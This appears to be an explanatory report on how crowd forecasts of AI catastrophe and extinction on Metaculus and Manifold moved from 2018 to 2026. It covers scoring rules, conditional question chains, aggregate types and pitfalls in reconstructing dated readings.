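# How crowd forecasts of AI catastrophe moved from 2018 to 2026

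## What a crowd forecast of AI catastrophe measures

A crowd forecast is a single probability that a website computes from the guesses of many people. On Metaculus and Manifold, the two main platforms for this subject, anyone can sign up and forecast events such as an election, a Mars landing or a war. Since 2018, the subjects have included artificial intelligence (AI) killing a large part of humanity. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (Lehmann, 2025) lists The Economist, Forbes, The Washington Post and Vox among the outlets that have begun to use crowd predictions.

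A claim such as "forecasters became more worried after GPT-4" (the language model that OpenAI announced in March 2023) treats the forecast as a measure of opinion over time. Checking the claim requires dated values of the forecast and an explanation of why they differ, which is much harder to get than the values.

In the *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, the user Tamay asks whether AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. A copy of the page with news headlines from mid-September 2024 shows a probability of 35% from 368 forecasters. A sidebar next to a question by another user, lbiii (2024), shows 27% after 433 people had answered.

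The forecast may have fallen because the forecasters learned something. Perhaps a new AI system performed worse than expected, or a safety technique worked, and people who had said 50% now said 30%. Most readers assume something like this when a forecast moves.

Attention can also move a crowd forecast. A forecast on Metaculus stands until the forecaster changes or withdraws it, so the crowd figure on a question with little activity can consist largely of old opinions. If a front-page story brings people back to enter beliefs they formed months earlier, the figure jumps on the day of the story. Even re-entering an unchanged forecast can shift the figure slightly, because recent forecasts get more weight.

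A crowd forecast can also change because different people are answering, which statisticians call a composition effect. Metaculus gives an example in its general guide, though for another purpose. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the crowd forecast is 70%. Cedar arrives the next day with 20%, and the forecast drops to 60%. Two days later Bailey withdraws and it drops to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

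These causes tend to occur together. When a striking new model comes out, forecasters learn something about the technology, newspapers cover it heavily, and new people join the forecasting site, all within the same two weeks. A rise in the forecast then could come from any combination of the three.

### Two platforms, two kinds of number

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, which Lehmann dates to 2015. By Lehmann's count, users had submitted more than ten thousand questions and made over two million forecasts by 2025. Users forecast by dragging a slider to a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, which they can revise until the question closes. They don't buy shares or stake anything. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus says that leaderboards, tournaments with prizes and the wish to be right motivate its forecasters.

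Once the outcome is known, Metaculus scores each forecast with a logarithmic rule. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes several versions. For a yes-or-no question the simplest, the Baseline score, works out as

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% earns nothing either way. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. Rules of this kind are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by entering what they really believe. Someone who believes 80% and enters 80% can expect 28 points; if they exaggerate to 90%, the expectation falls to 21. The site averages scores over the whole life of a question, so a forecast counts in proportion to how long it stood.

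Metaculus has published two different summaries of the same forecasts, so a cited "Metaculus forecast" could be either one. The community prediction, which is public, is a median of forecasters' latest answers that gives more weight to recent ones. The Metaculus Prediction gives extra weight to forecasters with good track records. Lehmann notes that the site usually hid it while a question was open, and Metaculus has deprecated it since November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the two were almost equally accurate, with average squared errors of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction. This is little evidence of how far apart they could be on a question about the end of the world.

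Metaculus reports that, among resolved questions, events it rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But Lehmann found that it did worse than a very simple model on a small set of questions, mostly from 2022, about whether currencies would fall past a given threshold. The model was a random walk, which projects past volatility forward and assumes no trend. The Metaculus Prediction had a mean squared error of 0.0725, compared with 0.0421 for the random walk and 0.25 for answering 50% every time. This test was narrow, and it was also severe because exchange rates are notoriously hard to forecast. The more basic problem is that both results come from questions with known answers. A question about whether AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 cannot resolve "no" until 2100, so there is no comparable track record for it.

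Manifold is a prediction market where users trade shares in outcomes with a play currency called mana. According to an early version of its guide, every new user received 500 mana and could not convert it to cash. Ahmed reports in *Manifold Predictions Review* that Manifold launched in 2021, later added a sweepstakes programme, then ended it in February 2025 and returned to mana alone.

In a prediction market, the price of a share serves as the probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* explains why, using a share that pays $1 if the event happens. If the share trades at $0.20, the market's estimate is 20%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 30% expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The price settles when nobody expects to profit from buying or selling.

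The two platforms can disagree even when their users hold the same opinions. One vote among several hundred hardly shifts a median, while a single trader with a large balance can shift a thin market substantially, at least until somebody bets the other way. Manifold's users also write their own markets, so the wording varies by author.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Forecasters have answered questions about outcomes that differ in size by a factor of tens of millions, and news stories often call all of them "AI risk". The terms below have fixed meanings from here on.

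| Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans remain alive |
| Near-extinction | A global catastrophe goes on to cut the human population by at least 95% within 25 years |
| Global catastrophe | The human population falls by at least 10% within five years or less, from any cause |
| AI catastrophe | A global catastrophe that results principally from the deployment of AI systems |
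| Smaller mass-casualty event | An AI system causes deaths or damage above a stated threshold, well short of a global catastrophe |

Tamay (2018) opened the question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* on 11 October 2018. A global catastrophe here means a fall of that size, which is at least 800 million people when about eight billion are alive. The fall could be caused by a pandemic or a nuclear war, with no involvement from AI.

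Near-extinction would leave at most about 400 million survivors, which is more than the current population of the United States. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 22% chance that, if the population fell below 400 million, the survivors would die out within twenty years. Only 44 people had answered, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, reporting a near-extinction forecast as "the chance that AI wipes us out" may overstate the risk of extinction several times over.

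Even extinction has more than one definition. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), the oldest and busiest question, covers every cause. It has drawn about 1,800 forecasters, and their forecast was 1% in a copy from late 2025 or later. The question by lbiii covers only AI and sets the threshold at a population below 5,000. Its forecast was 2%. Both forecasts can be right only if humanity often recovers after falling to a few thousand people. More likely, two groups answered the two questions without checking their forecasts against each other.

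Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* sets a low threshold for catastrophe. It requires at least $1 billion of damage directly caused by an AI system's decisions, actions or output. Each death counts as $10 million, so a hundred deaths are enough. One copy of the market priced such an incident by the end of 2030 at 71%. It can therefore be fair to report both that forecasters expect an AI disaster and that they think AI will almost certainly not kill everyone.

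### Conditional questions

Much of the Metaculus record comes from conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate the probability of one event if another occurs. Metaculus explains them with the example of whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today. If today stays dry, the site annuls the question and scores nobody. If it rains, the question becomes an ordinary one about tomorrow.

Multiplying such answers gives an implied probability, which is one that nobody forecast directly. If the chance of rain today is 40%, and the chance of rain tomorrow given rain today is 70%, the implied probability of rain on both days is 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%.

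The Ragnarök questions form a chain of this kind. The first is whether there will be a global catastrophe by 2100, the second is whether AI will be the cause if there is one, and the third is whether such an AI catastrophe will become a near-extinction. One copy of the page for the third question in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, with headlines from October 2024, shows community predictions of 30%, 37% and 68% for the three questions. Multiplying the first two gives an implied probability of about 11% for an AI catastrophe, and multiplying that by the third gives 7.5% for near-extinction through AI.

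The second answer in the chain is AI's share of all catastrophic risk, which can fall because other risks grew. If a crowd puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from everything else at 20%, then, ignoring overlaps, the chance of a catastrophe is 30% and AI's share is a third. If a war then raises the other risks to 30%, the total becomes 40% and AI's share drops to a quarter, even though the risk from AI hasn't changed. Growth in other risks could in principle explain the entire fall from 35% to 27% on the "caused by AI" question. Measuring fear of AI therefore requires reading that question together with the one before it.

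### Why the level is suspect

Scoring gives forecasters a reason to understate the risk of human extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 5%. If humanity survives, a forecast of 5% earns about 93 points under the rule above, while a forecast of 0.1% earns almost 100. The low forecast is heavily penalised only if humanity goes extinct, when no one is left to receive the score. (Traders on Manifold have discussed exceptions, such as a world where every biological human has become an upload.) The incentive is weak, since few of today's forecasters will be around to see their score in 2100, but it favours low numbers and is a reason to doubt the level of an extinction forecast. If the bias stays roughly constant, though, a forecast that doubles still means that something about the crowd or its beliefs has changed.

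### Dates to measure against

Comparing a forecast's readings from before and after an event tests whether the event moved the forecast. The days or weeks between the two readings are the event window, and the dates below determine where each window falls.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot, to the public |
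| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers |

The first date is that of the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The ChatGPT date comes from *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025). The GPT-4 date comes from *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’* (Capelouto, 2023), which was published on the day of the release. The dates of the two letters and of o1-preview are the ones in common use and are not sourced here, though the o1 date fits the news headlines of 13 September 2024 on Tamay's question page.

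The table has no row for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, because they arrived through a series of releases and incidents in 2025 and 2026, and any single date would be arbitrary. A test of one of those events would need to use that event's own date.

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter eight days after the GPT-4 announcement. Any window that extends more than a week past the announcement therefore includes both events, and a rise in the forecast during that window could be a response to either. Aguirre co-founded both the institute and Metaculus. This isn't evidence that anyone interfered with the numbers, but it makes some overlap between the letter's readers and Metaculus forecasters more likely.

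## Rebuilding the history of a forecast

Rebuilding a forecast's history starts with choosing a question whose wording never changed, because an edit to the question can move the forecast as easily as a real event can.

According to Metaculus, its administrators sometimes clarify or edit a question that is already open, usually because it is new, contradictory or missing a detail. They can also combine several questions into a group, which replaces their original pages with a single group page. An old link may therefore lead to something different from what forecasters answered at the time. The surest check is to compare the wording in the oldest and newest archived copies.

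The next step is to get the forecast's history, preferably from Metaculus itself. On 15 February 2023, Metaculus (2023) launched an application programming interface (API), which lets a computer program request data directly, with aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* has already used such data for 259 AI questions, with each community prediction taken a quarter of the way through the question's life.

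Outsiders can still download the history of a Metaculus question. skills.sh's *Metaculus API*, a third-party guide from March 2026 or earlier, explains that every request needs an access token, which users find in their account settings. Users identify the question by the number in its web address, and Metaculus returns a compressed folder of spreadsheet files. Each entry in the history includes the forecast, an interval around it, the number of people contributing to it, and the entry's start and end times. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, requesting a single question page also returns the full history of the community prediction.

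By default, the download leaves out some data points, so the series may have few readings in the week that matters. Switching off the "minimize" option prevents this thinning. The download also defaults to the community prediction and excludes forecasts from bots, and both settings are right for this purpose.

Metaculus lets only administrators and approved users download a whole project at once or select forecasters by user ID. Researchers can ask Metaculus for private data, as niplav notes in describing a software library for forecasting datasets. A history of medians doesn't show who changed their mind, so someone who wants to know whether new forecasters moved the median may need to request that data.

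Without the download, a researcher can collect archived pages and posts that quote a value. Each reading then needs a date from inside the page, such as a comment's timestamp, because the date the page was archived is only the latest date the reading could have.

Each reading also needs a forecaster count and some measure of spread. Metaculus keeps two counts, one of everyone who has forecast on a question and one of those contributing to the forecast at a given moment. The gap between them grows as people withdraw. The quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, are the best measure of spread, but a mean next to the median also helps. On the last of the Ragnarök questions, Tamay's page from October 2024 shows a median of 68% and a mean of 60% among 226 forecasters, so a minority must have given answers far below the median.

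Finally, every reading in a series has to come from the same aggregate, either the community prediction or the Metaculus Prediction.

### The three-question chain

Nearly every Metaculus figure for AI catastrophe comes from the Ragnarök chain (questions 1493, 1495 and 2513). The table gives their community predictions in early 2025.

| Question | Community prediction | Middle half of forecasters |
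|---|---|---|
| 1493: Will there be a global catastrophe by 2100? | 33% | 14% to 52% |
| 1495: If there is one, will AI be the cause? | 40% | 15% to 75% |
| 2513: If AI causes one, will it cut the population by at least 95%? | 50% | 15% to 87.5% |

Write C for a global catastrophe, A for an AI catastrophe and E for near-extinction through AI. The vertical bar means "given". Then

P(A) = P(C) × P(A | C) = 0.33 × 0.40 = 0.132

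P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) = 0.132 × 0.50 = 0.066

The implied probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 13.2%, and that of near-extinction through AI is 6.6%.

The decimals overstate how precise these estimates are. If each input is rounded to a whole percentage, 33% could be anything from 32.5% to 33.5%. Allowing for this rounding in all three questions gives a range of 12.8% to 13.6% for an AI catastrophe and 6.4% to 6.9% for near-extinction. Rounding alone may therefore explain a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two readings of the near-extinction figure.

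Multiplying the three answers also makes it hard to see which ones changed. The implied chance of near-extinction fell from 7.5% in October 2024 to 6.6% in early 2025 only because the answer to question 2513, about how deadly an AI catastrophe would be, fell from 68% to 50%. Over the same period, forecasters raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 30% to 33% and AI's share of it from 37% to 40%, so the implied chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 11.1% to 13.2%. Any history of the product should therefore print the three answers next to it.

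### Why the product is fragile

Different groups of people answered the three questions. In September 2024, 368 people had answered the question about AI's share, while the question about near-extinction had 226 forecasters a few weeks later. At least a third of those who answered the question about AI's share had therefore not answered the one about near-extinction. People who find an AI catastrophe far-fetched may well skip a question that starts by assuming one. If so, the 50% comes from a more worried group than the 33% does, and the product may not match any individual forecaster's view.

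Metaculus doesn't force answers to related questions to agree, either. The Ragnarök series asks about seven possible causes of a global catastrophe, and at one point the answers were as follows:

| Cause, if a global catastrophe occurs | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 30% |
| Biotechnology | 27% |
| Something else | 21% |
| Natural pandemic | 11% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% |
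| Nanotechnology | 3% |

The shares add up to 132%. Some excess is legitimate, since more than one catastrophe could happen this century. But if each catastrophe has one principal cause and forecasters expect at most one catastrophe, the shares should total 100%. Scaling them down proportionally would reduce AI's share from 34% to 26% and lower every implied probability later in the chain by about a quarter.

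Even if the same people answered every question, multiplying medians could give the wrong result. Suppose three forecasters answer the first two questions in the chain:

| Forecaster | Global catastrophe | Caused by AI, if it happens | Their own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Chloe | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, yet the median forecaster in this group believes the risk is 9%. Multiplying medians can also give too low a figure. If the three pairs of answers are 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%, the medians multiply to 4% while the median product is 18%. The shortcut works when forecasters fall in the same order on every question, because the same person is then always in the middle. Someone whose main fear is nuclear war breaks that pattern by giving a high answer to the first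 question and a low one to the second.

The early-2025 quartiles show wide disagreement behind the 6.6% figure. A person at the lower quartile on all three questions would put near-extinction through AI at 0.14 × 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.3%. A person at the upper quartile on all three would put it at 0.52 × 0.75 × 0.875, or 34%. Perhaps few people sit at the same quartile on every question, but a hundredfold range means the crowd had nothing close to a shared view.

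The spread on question 2513 also makes its median unstable. A quarter of forecasters are at 15% or below and another quarter are at 87.5% or above, so there may be few near the middle. If so, a few new forecasters on one side can move the median many points. The median may therefore have dropped from 68% to 50% without many forecasters changing their minds.

### An old number on a newer page

A copy of question 2513 archived in October 2025 shows the 68% from the previous section, but the question's opening and closing dates are blank. The 68% appears to be the forecast at the time of archiving, though this is an assumption.

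Metaculus displays dated news articles next to its questions. The ones on this copy, from Forbes, Newsweek and the New York Post, all appeared on 9 or 10 October 2024. A page generated a year later would very likely have had newer articles, so the 68% is probably a year older than the storage date. However, the articles only prove that the page can't be older than 10 October 2024. The downloaded history could confirm or correct this date.

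The forecast fell from 68% in October 2024 to 50% in early 2025. Using the wrong date for the 68% figure would make the forecast appear to rise from 50% to 68% during 2025. Because AI agents spread that year, someone looking for a link between agents and fear of extinction would think they had found one.

### Splicing two aggregates

While a question was open, users with enough standing on the site could spend tachyons, an internal currency, to unlock the Metaculus Prediction. Some published it, so old posts contain both aggregates.

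The Metaculus Prediction was lower than the community prediction on at least one question in the chain. When the community prediction for a global catastrophe stood at 24%, Metaculus staff confirmed that the Metaculus Prediction was between 14% and 24%. The weighting can produce such a gap if forecasters with good track records give lower answers than everyone else. Metaculus's adjustment for each user's calibration can also produce one.

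A forum post reports a much larger gap, with the implied chance of near-extinction from all causes at 12.16% under the community prediction and 3.66% under the Metaculus Prediction. Using the first figure for one year and the second for the next would make the risk appear to have fallen by 70%.

There is reason to suspect that the 12.16% carries the wrong label. In September 2023 the author of the Ragnarök questions updated a table of risks for the same seven causes, based on the Metaculus Prediction. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one global catastrophe is

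1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₇),

where each p is the probability of a catastrophe from one cause. With the seven values in the table, this comes to 12.16%, the same as the forum post's figure to the second decimal place. The same calculation for near-extinction gives 3.65%. The post may therefore have compared two outcomes under one aggregate, rather than one outcome under two. It could be a coincidence, but the match is close enough that nobody should use the ratio of 12.16 to 3.66 to convert one aggregate into the other.

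Even without that post, splicing the two aggregates could mislead readers. The September 2023 table gives a 6.16% chance of an AI catastrophe, and the community predictions of early 2025 imply 13.2%. On a single graph, the risk would appear to more than double in under two years, just as the first reasoning models came out. Some or all of that increase could come from the change of aggregate. A history that runs to 2026 has to use the community prediction throughout, with the Metaculus Prediction as a separate line that stops in 2024.

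### A summary that didn't match its table

The same table contains another trap. Its author had published an earlier version in June 2022 and replaced the numbers in September 2023, but the text below still put the total risk at about 17% for a global catastrophe and about 1.9% for near-extinction. Applying the independence formula to both versions of the table gives different results:

| Outcome by 2100, all causes | Summary in the text | From the June 2022 numbers | From the September 2023 numbers |
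|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | about 17% | 9.3% | 12.2% |
| Near-extinction | about 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

The near-extinction summary matches the 2022 numbers but is about half of what the 2023 numbers imply. A reader who took it as the value for September 2023 would conclude that the risk had not changed in fifteen months, when the implied risk had nearly doubled. The 17% matches neither version, so it presumably comes from an even earlier set of forecasts. The text also lists nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a catastrophe, although AI ranks first in both versions.

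When a post contains both a table and a summary, it is safest to recalculate the summary from the table and discard the published one if the two disagree.

### Did changes to the site alter the stored history?

A download made in 2026 gives the right history only if Metaculus preserved the old values. The most obvious threat to them is the complete rewrite of the website, which *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source* (Sylvain, 2024) announced on 7 October 2024. Shortly before it, *Updates to Metaculus API* (christian) described the coming data changes for developers. Metaculus renamed the community prediction "recency_weighted", moved both aggregates to a different place in the file, and removed many fields. The notice mentions no change to past forecasts.

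The few surviving readings from before and after the rewrite don't suggest a break. The community prediction on AI's share of catastrophic risk was 35% in mid-September 2024 and 37% around 10 October. That two-point difference is well within ordinary movement, although data from one question can't rule out a problem elsewhere.

Metaculus may also recalculate old values. The guide on skills.sh describes the option to include bots as part of an "aggregation recalculation", which implies that the site can rebuild an aggregate from individual forecasts. If it did so with a newer formula, the download would give the median as Metaculus would calculate it now, which might differ from the one visitors saw in 2019. Some of the fields that christian listed for removal had names ending in "v2", which suggests that the calculation or its format had already changed at least once.

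Archived pages can be used to check the downloaded history. If a page from a known date shows 35% and the download has 35% for the same day, that is evidence that the download is accurate. Several matches spread across the years would justify trusting the days in between. If the values differ by a constant amount, the formula probably changed, and the download is still the better guide to movement because it uses one formula for the whole period.

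Forecasts can also expire. If a forecaster sets an end time, Metaculus automatically withdraws the forecast when that time passes. On 18 June 2025, Metaculus announced "Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal". Withdrawals aren't retroactive, so they don't change the earlier history. But on a question where many forecasts are years old, a lot of them expiring at once could shift the crowd forecast even if nobody enters a new one. A sudden fall in the count of contributing forecasters would reveal this, so any comparison that spans June 2025 needs that count from before and after that month.

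## Metaculus from 2018 to the 2023 open letters

The Ragnarök chain opened in October 2018, but its earliest surviving values date from February 2021. Tamay added the question about AI's share of catastrophic risk on 13 October 2018, two days after the first question. The third, about whether an AI catastrophe would become a near-extinction, followed on 13 January 2019, so the chain has no implied probability of near-extinction for 2018.

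These are the dated readings that survive up to March 2024:

| Date | Outcome | Reading | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2020 | Odds of an AI catastrophe, relative to 21 August 2019 | Half or double | Community prediction |
| 10 February 2021 | AI catastrophe | 3.99% | Metaculus Prediction |
| 10 February 2021 | Near-extinction through AI | 1.88% | Metaculus Prediction |
| About February 2021 | Global catastrophe | 24% | Community prediction |
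| About February 2021 | AI is the cause, if there is one | 22% | Community prediction |
| About February 2021 | Near-extinction, if AI causes one | 51% | Community prediction |
| 4 May 2021 | Global catastrophe | 24% | Community prediction |
| 14 May 2021 | Global catastrophe | Between 14% and 24% | Metaculus Prediction |
| 19 June 2022 | AI catastrophe | 3.06% | Metaculus Prediction |
| 19 June 2022 | Near-extinction through AI | 1.56% | Metaculus Prediction |
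| 24 September 2023 | AI catastrophe | 6.16% | Metaculus Prediction |
| 24 September 2023 | Near-extinction through AI | 3.39% | Metaculus Prediction |
| 4 March 2024 | Global catastrophe | 36% | Community prediction |

The Metaculus Prediction has three comparable readings, in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The only complete set of answers for the community prediction is from early 2021, and that date is an inference.

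### The first results

*Ragnarök series* (Besiroglu, 2019), from 15 October 2019, reviewed a year of forecasts and is the earliest summary of results with a surviving record. Its author, Tamay Besiroglu, is the Tamay who wrote the questions. A catalogue entry mentions a new visualisation tool and a larger set of predictions than in an earlier analysis, but gives no probabilities. The entry's abstract is AI-generated, so it may be wrong that there was an earlier analysis.

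In April 2020, *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) announced a public spreadsheet of published guesses about the end of humanity. Its creator, Michael Aird, last updated one surviving copy on 20 May 2020. The AI section of that copy's main sheet has no figure from Metaculus. It does include the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for an existential catastrophe by 2120, and a 2008 conference's median estimate of 5% for extinction by 2100.

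The Metaculus forecast that Aird does list is for human extinction from any cause. On 3 July 2019, its median was 1% and its mean was 8%. Aird took both values from an academic review rather than from Metaculus itself.

### The question about doubling or halving

On 23 August 2019, Metaculus (2019) opened question 3040, in which users forecast a change in their own crowd's opinion. They had to say when the community prediction for an AI catastrophe by 2100 would either halve or double from its value two days earlier. The title measures the change in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

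odds = p / (1 − p)

A 5% probability corresponds to odds of 0.053. Doubling those odds gives a probability of 9.5%, and halving them gives 2.6%. For small probabilities, doubling the odds is almost the same as doubling the probability.

Questions like this appeal to people who study long-range forecasting because they can be scored decades before 2100. Metaculus (2018) opened another on 5 November 2018, about whether the site will still predict in 2040 that AI poses a global catastrophic risk.

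Question 3040 could be scored much sooner than its forecasters expected. Their median date was 11 November 2022, and they gave a 25% chance that the change would happen by 10 September 2020. Metaculus resolved the question as 1 March 2020, about six months after the starting date and before OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. That date may be approximate, since it is the first of a month.

The two archived copies of the page don't show the starting value or the direction of the change, and they preserve no comments that might explain it. They list 27 and 26 forecasters, so the date forecast came from a very small group.

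There is a weak reason to guess that the odds halved. Someone who expects to raise their forecast next month should raise it today, so a consistent forecast has no predictable direction. Suppose it stands at 5% and will eventually reach either 9.5% or 2.6%. If q is the chance that it reaches 9.5% first, today's forecast has to equal the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

9.5q + 2.6(1 − q) = 5

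This gives q of about 35%, which makes halving nearly twice as likely as doubling. But real crowds are not that consistent, and a few new forecasters could easily have raised this one's estimate.

One person can also move the forecast on a question with little activity. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* quotes the forecaster Linch as saying that a single comment "arguably changed the community's estimates by ~10%". COVID-19, which was spreading internationally by 1 March 2020, may also have changed answers to the first question in the chain. No surviving evidence favours either explanation.

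Whatever the cause, the forecast changed by a factor of two in about six months, and none of the landmark models in the event table was released in that time. A later doubling over a longer period is therefore weaker evidence that forecasters reacted to ChatGPT or GPT-4 than it would be if the forecast had been stable before.

### GPT-3 and the readings from 2021

Nobody can measure GPT-3's effect on the chain from the surviving readings, because none of them dates from before May 2020, when the GPT-3 paper came out.

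Only the extinction question has forecasts recorded both before and after the paper. *Fixed typos* (NunoSempere, 2021), a code update from 16 March 2021, replaced the July 2019 figures with a median of 1% and a mean of 7%. The median had not changed, and the mean was one percentage point lower. This is weak evidence against a large jump in fear of extinction. The medians are rounded to whole percentages, so a rise from 0.6% to 1.4% would not show, and the two sets of figures are twenty months apart. The question also covers every cause of extinction, so a small increase in the risk from AI might not be visible in the forecasts.

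The earliest surviving values for the chain come from Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, published on 10 February 2021. He later replaced the numbers twice, but the description of an audio version preserves the original text. Tamay originally put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3.99%, just below nuclear war and biotechnology at 4.18% each. The risk of near-extinction was already much higher from AI, at 1.88%, than from nuclear war, at 0.29%.

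The later editions' claim that nuclear war and engineered pathogens are the likeliest causes of a catastrophe comes from the original text, and it was still true in February 2021. The original text gave a total of 13.85%, so it isn't the source of their 17% total.

Community predictions for all three questions probably survive from the same month. On 24 February 2021, a commenter under Tamay's post shared the first 120 results of a search for "existential risk" across several forecasting sites. A surviving spreadsheet that looks like the output of that search lists 24% for a global catastrophe, 22% for AI's share and 51% for near-extinction if AI causes a catastrophe. Another commenter read the same 24% on the live page on 4 May, which supports a date in early 2021 but doesn't prove it.

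Multiplying these answers gives

P(A) = 0.24 × 0.22 = 0.053

P(E) = 0.053 × 0.51 = 0.027

so the community prediction implied a 5.3% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 2.7% chance of near-extinction through AI. Both are higher than the Metaculus Prediction of about the same date, by roughly a third for a catastrophe and by more than 40% for near-extinction. One such comparison, with an uncertain date, isn't enough to convert later readings from one aggregate to the other.

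The early-2021 figure narrows the possibilities for question 3040. If the crowd forecast had stayed at about 5.3% since March 2020, it started at either 2.7% or 10% in August 2019. Starting at 2.7% would mean that forecasters had become more worried before GPT-3, while starting at 10% would mean that they had become less worried.

In the comments under Tamay's table, readers argued over whether the scoring pushes extinction forecasts down. Pablo estimated how likely the points were to matter to a forecaster in 2100. He gave Metaculus a 6% chance of still existing, the user a 1% chance of being alive, and a surviving user perhaps a 15% chance of still caring about the points, for a combined chance of about one in 10,000. Linch thought Pablo's estimate of survival was too low. The incentive to forecast low is weaker still for an AI catastrophe, because a 10% fall in the population would leave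 billions of people alive to see the scores.

### A fall before the rise

On 19 June 2022, Tamay updated the table at a reader's request. The next edition, from September 2023, wrongly describes this update as the original posting. Anyone who accepts that date would start the series at 3.06% and miss the higher figure from sixteen months earlier.

The three editions give these probabilities of a global catastrophe from each cause by 2100. All are Metaculus Predictions, and the last row is a sum that ignores overlaps.

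| Cause | February 2021 | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.99% | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| Nuclear war | 4.18% | 1.87% | 2.86% |
| Biotechnology | 4.18% | 2.21% | 1.52% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.71% | 0.51% | 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.57% | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| Natural pandemics | Not listed | 0.51% | 0.62% |
| Other risks | Not listed | 1.36% | 1.52% |
| Everything except AI | 10.64% | 6.63% | 6.54% |

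Every cause listed in 2021 had a lower probability in June 2022. The probability for AI fell by 23% and the probability for nuclear war by 55%, even though Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A fall across every cause is unlikely to come from news about any one technology.

The two new categories may explain part of the drop. A forecaster who had counted unknown dangers under biotechnology or nuclear war could now put them under "other risks". But the probabilities for the five original causes fell by 6.8 percentage points in total, and the new categories together account for only 1.9 points. The rest may come from a lower forecast for a global catastrophe of any kind, since each cause's probability is a fraction of that forecast. Metaculus could also have changed how it weighted forecasters. No 2022 reading of the first question survives to test either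 explanation.

June 2022 was therefore the lowest of the three readings, and choosing it as the baseline makes the later rise look larger. From February 2021 to September 2023, the odds of an AI catastrophe rose by a factor of 1.6, and the odds of near-extinction through AI rose by a factor of 1.8.

### The doubling between June 2022 and September 2023

The best-documented rise in the chain came between the second and third editions. The Metaculus Prediction for an AI catastrophe went from 3.06% to 6.16%, and for near-extinction through AI it went from 1.56% to 3.39%. In odds, the changes were

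AI catastrophe: 0.0316 to 0.0656, a factor of 2.1

Near-extinction through AI: 0.0158 to 0.0351, a factor of 2.2

Tamay described the two risks as "almost doubling", which slightly understates both changes.

The increase was specific to AI. The other six risks added up to 6.63% in June 2022 and 6.54% in September 2023, so forecasters had not become more pessimistic about everything. Among those six, biotechnology fell from 2.21% to 1.52%, a drop of about a third in its odds, while nuclear war rose from 1.87% to 2.86%, an increase of about half in its odds. AI's share of the summed risk rose from 32% to 49%.

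This also makes a general change in Metaculus's formula a less convincing explanation than it was for the earlier fall, because a formula that raised every forecast should have raised the biotechnology forecast too. A formula that gave more weight to a few skilled forecasters with a particular fear of AI could still produce the pattern.

Dividing the forecast probability of near-extinction by that of an AI catastrophe gives the implied chance that a catastrophe would become a near-extinction. This chance was 51% in June 2022 and 55% in September 2023, so most of the increase in the probability of near-extinction came from the higher probability of a catastrophe.

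By September 2023, Metaculus forecasts implied that AI was about 12.6 times as likely to cause near-extinction as all the other listed causes combined. Tamay's text still gives the ratio as "at least 5-times", which matches the June 2022 figures.

The two readings are 462 days apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT 164 days after the first reading and announced GPT-4 on day 268. The pause letter followed on day 276 and the extinction statement on day 345, almost four months before the second reading. The forecast may have risen after ChatGPT and then stayed flat, jumped in March 2023 and partly fallen back by September, or doubled before ChatGPT was released. The two readings are consistent with all three paths, so they can't show that forecasters doubled their estimate "after GPT-4".

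Forecasting activity increased during the same period. Tamay counted nearly 2,000 predictions on the series in February 2021, over 3,000 in what appears to be the June 2022 edition, and around 5,000 in September 2023. If those dates are right, the pace roughly doubled, from about 65 predictions a month to about 130. The totals include revisions and new questions, so they don't measure how many new forecasters joined.

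### An outside comparison from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, provides some context for the June 2022 reading. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the results. Participants included experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions. They discussed their forecasts in teams and had incentives to explain them well.

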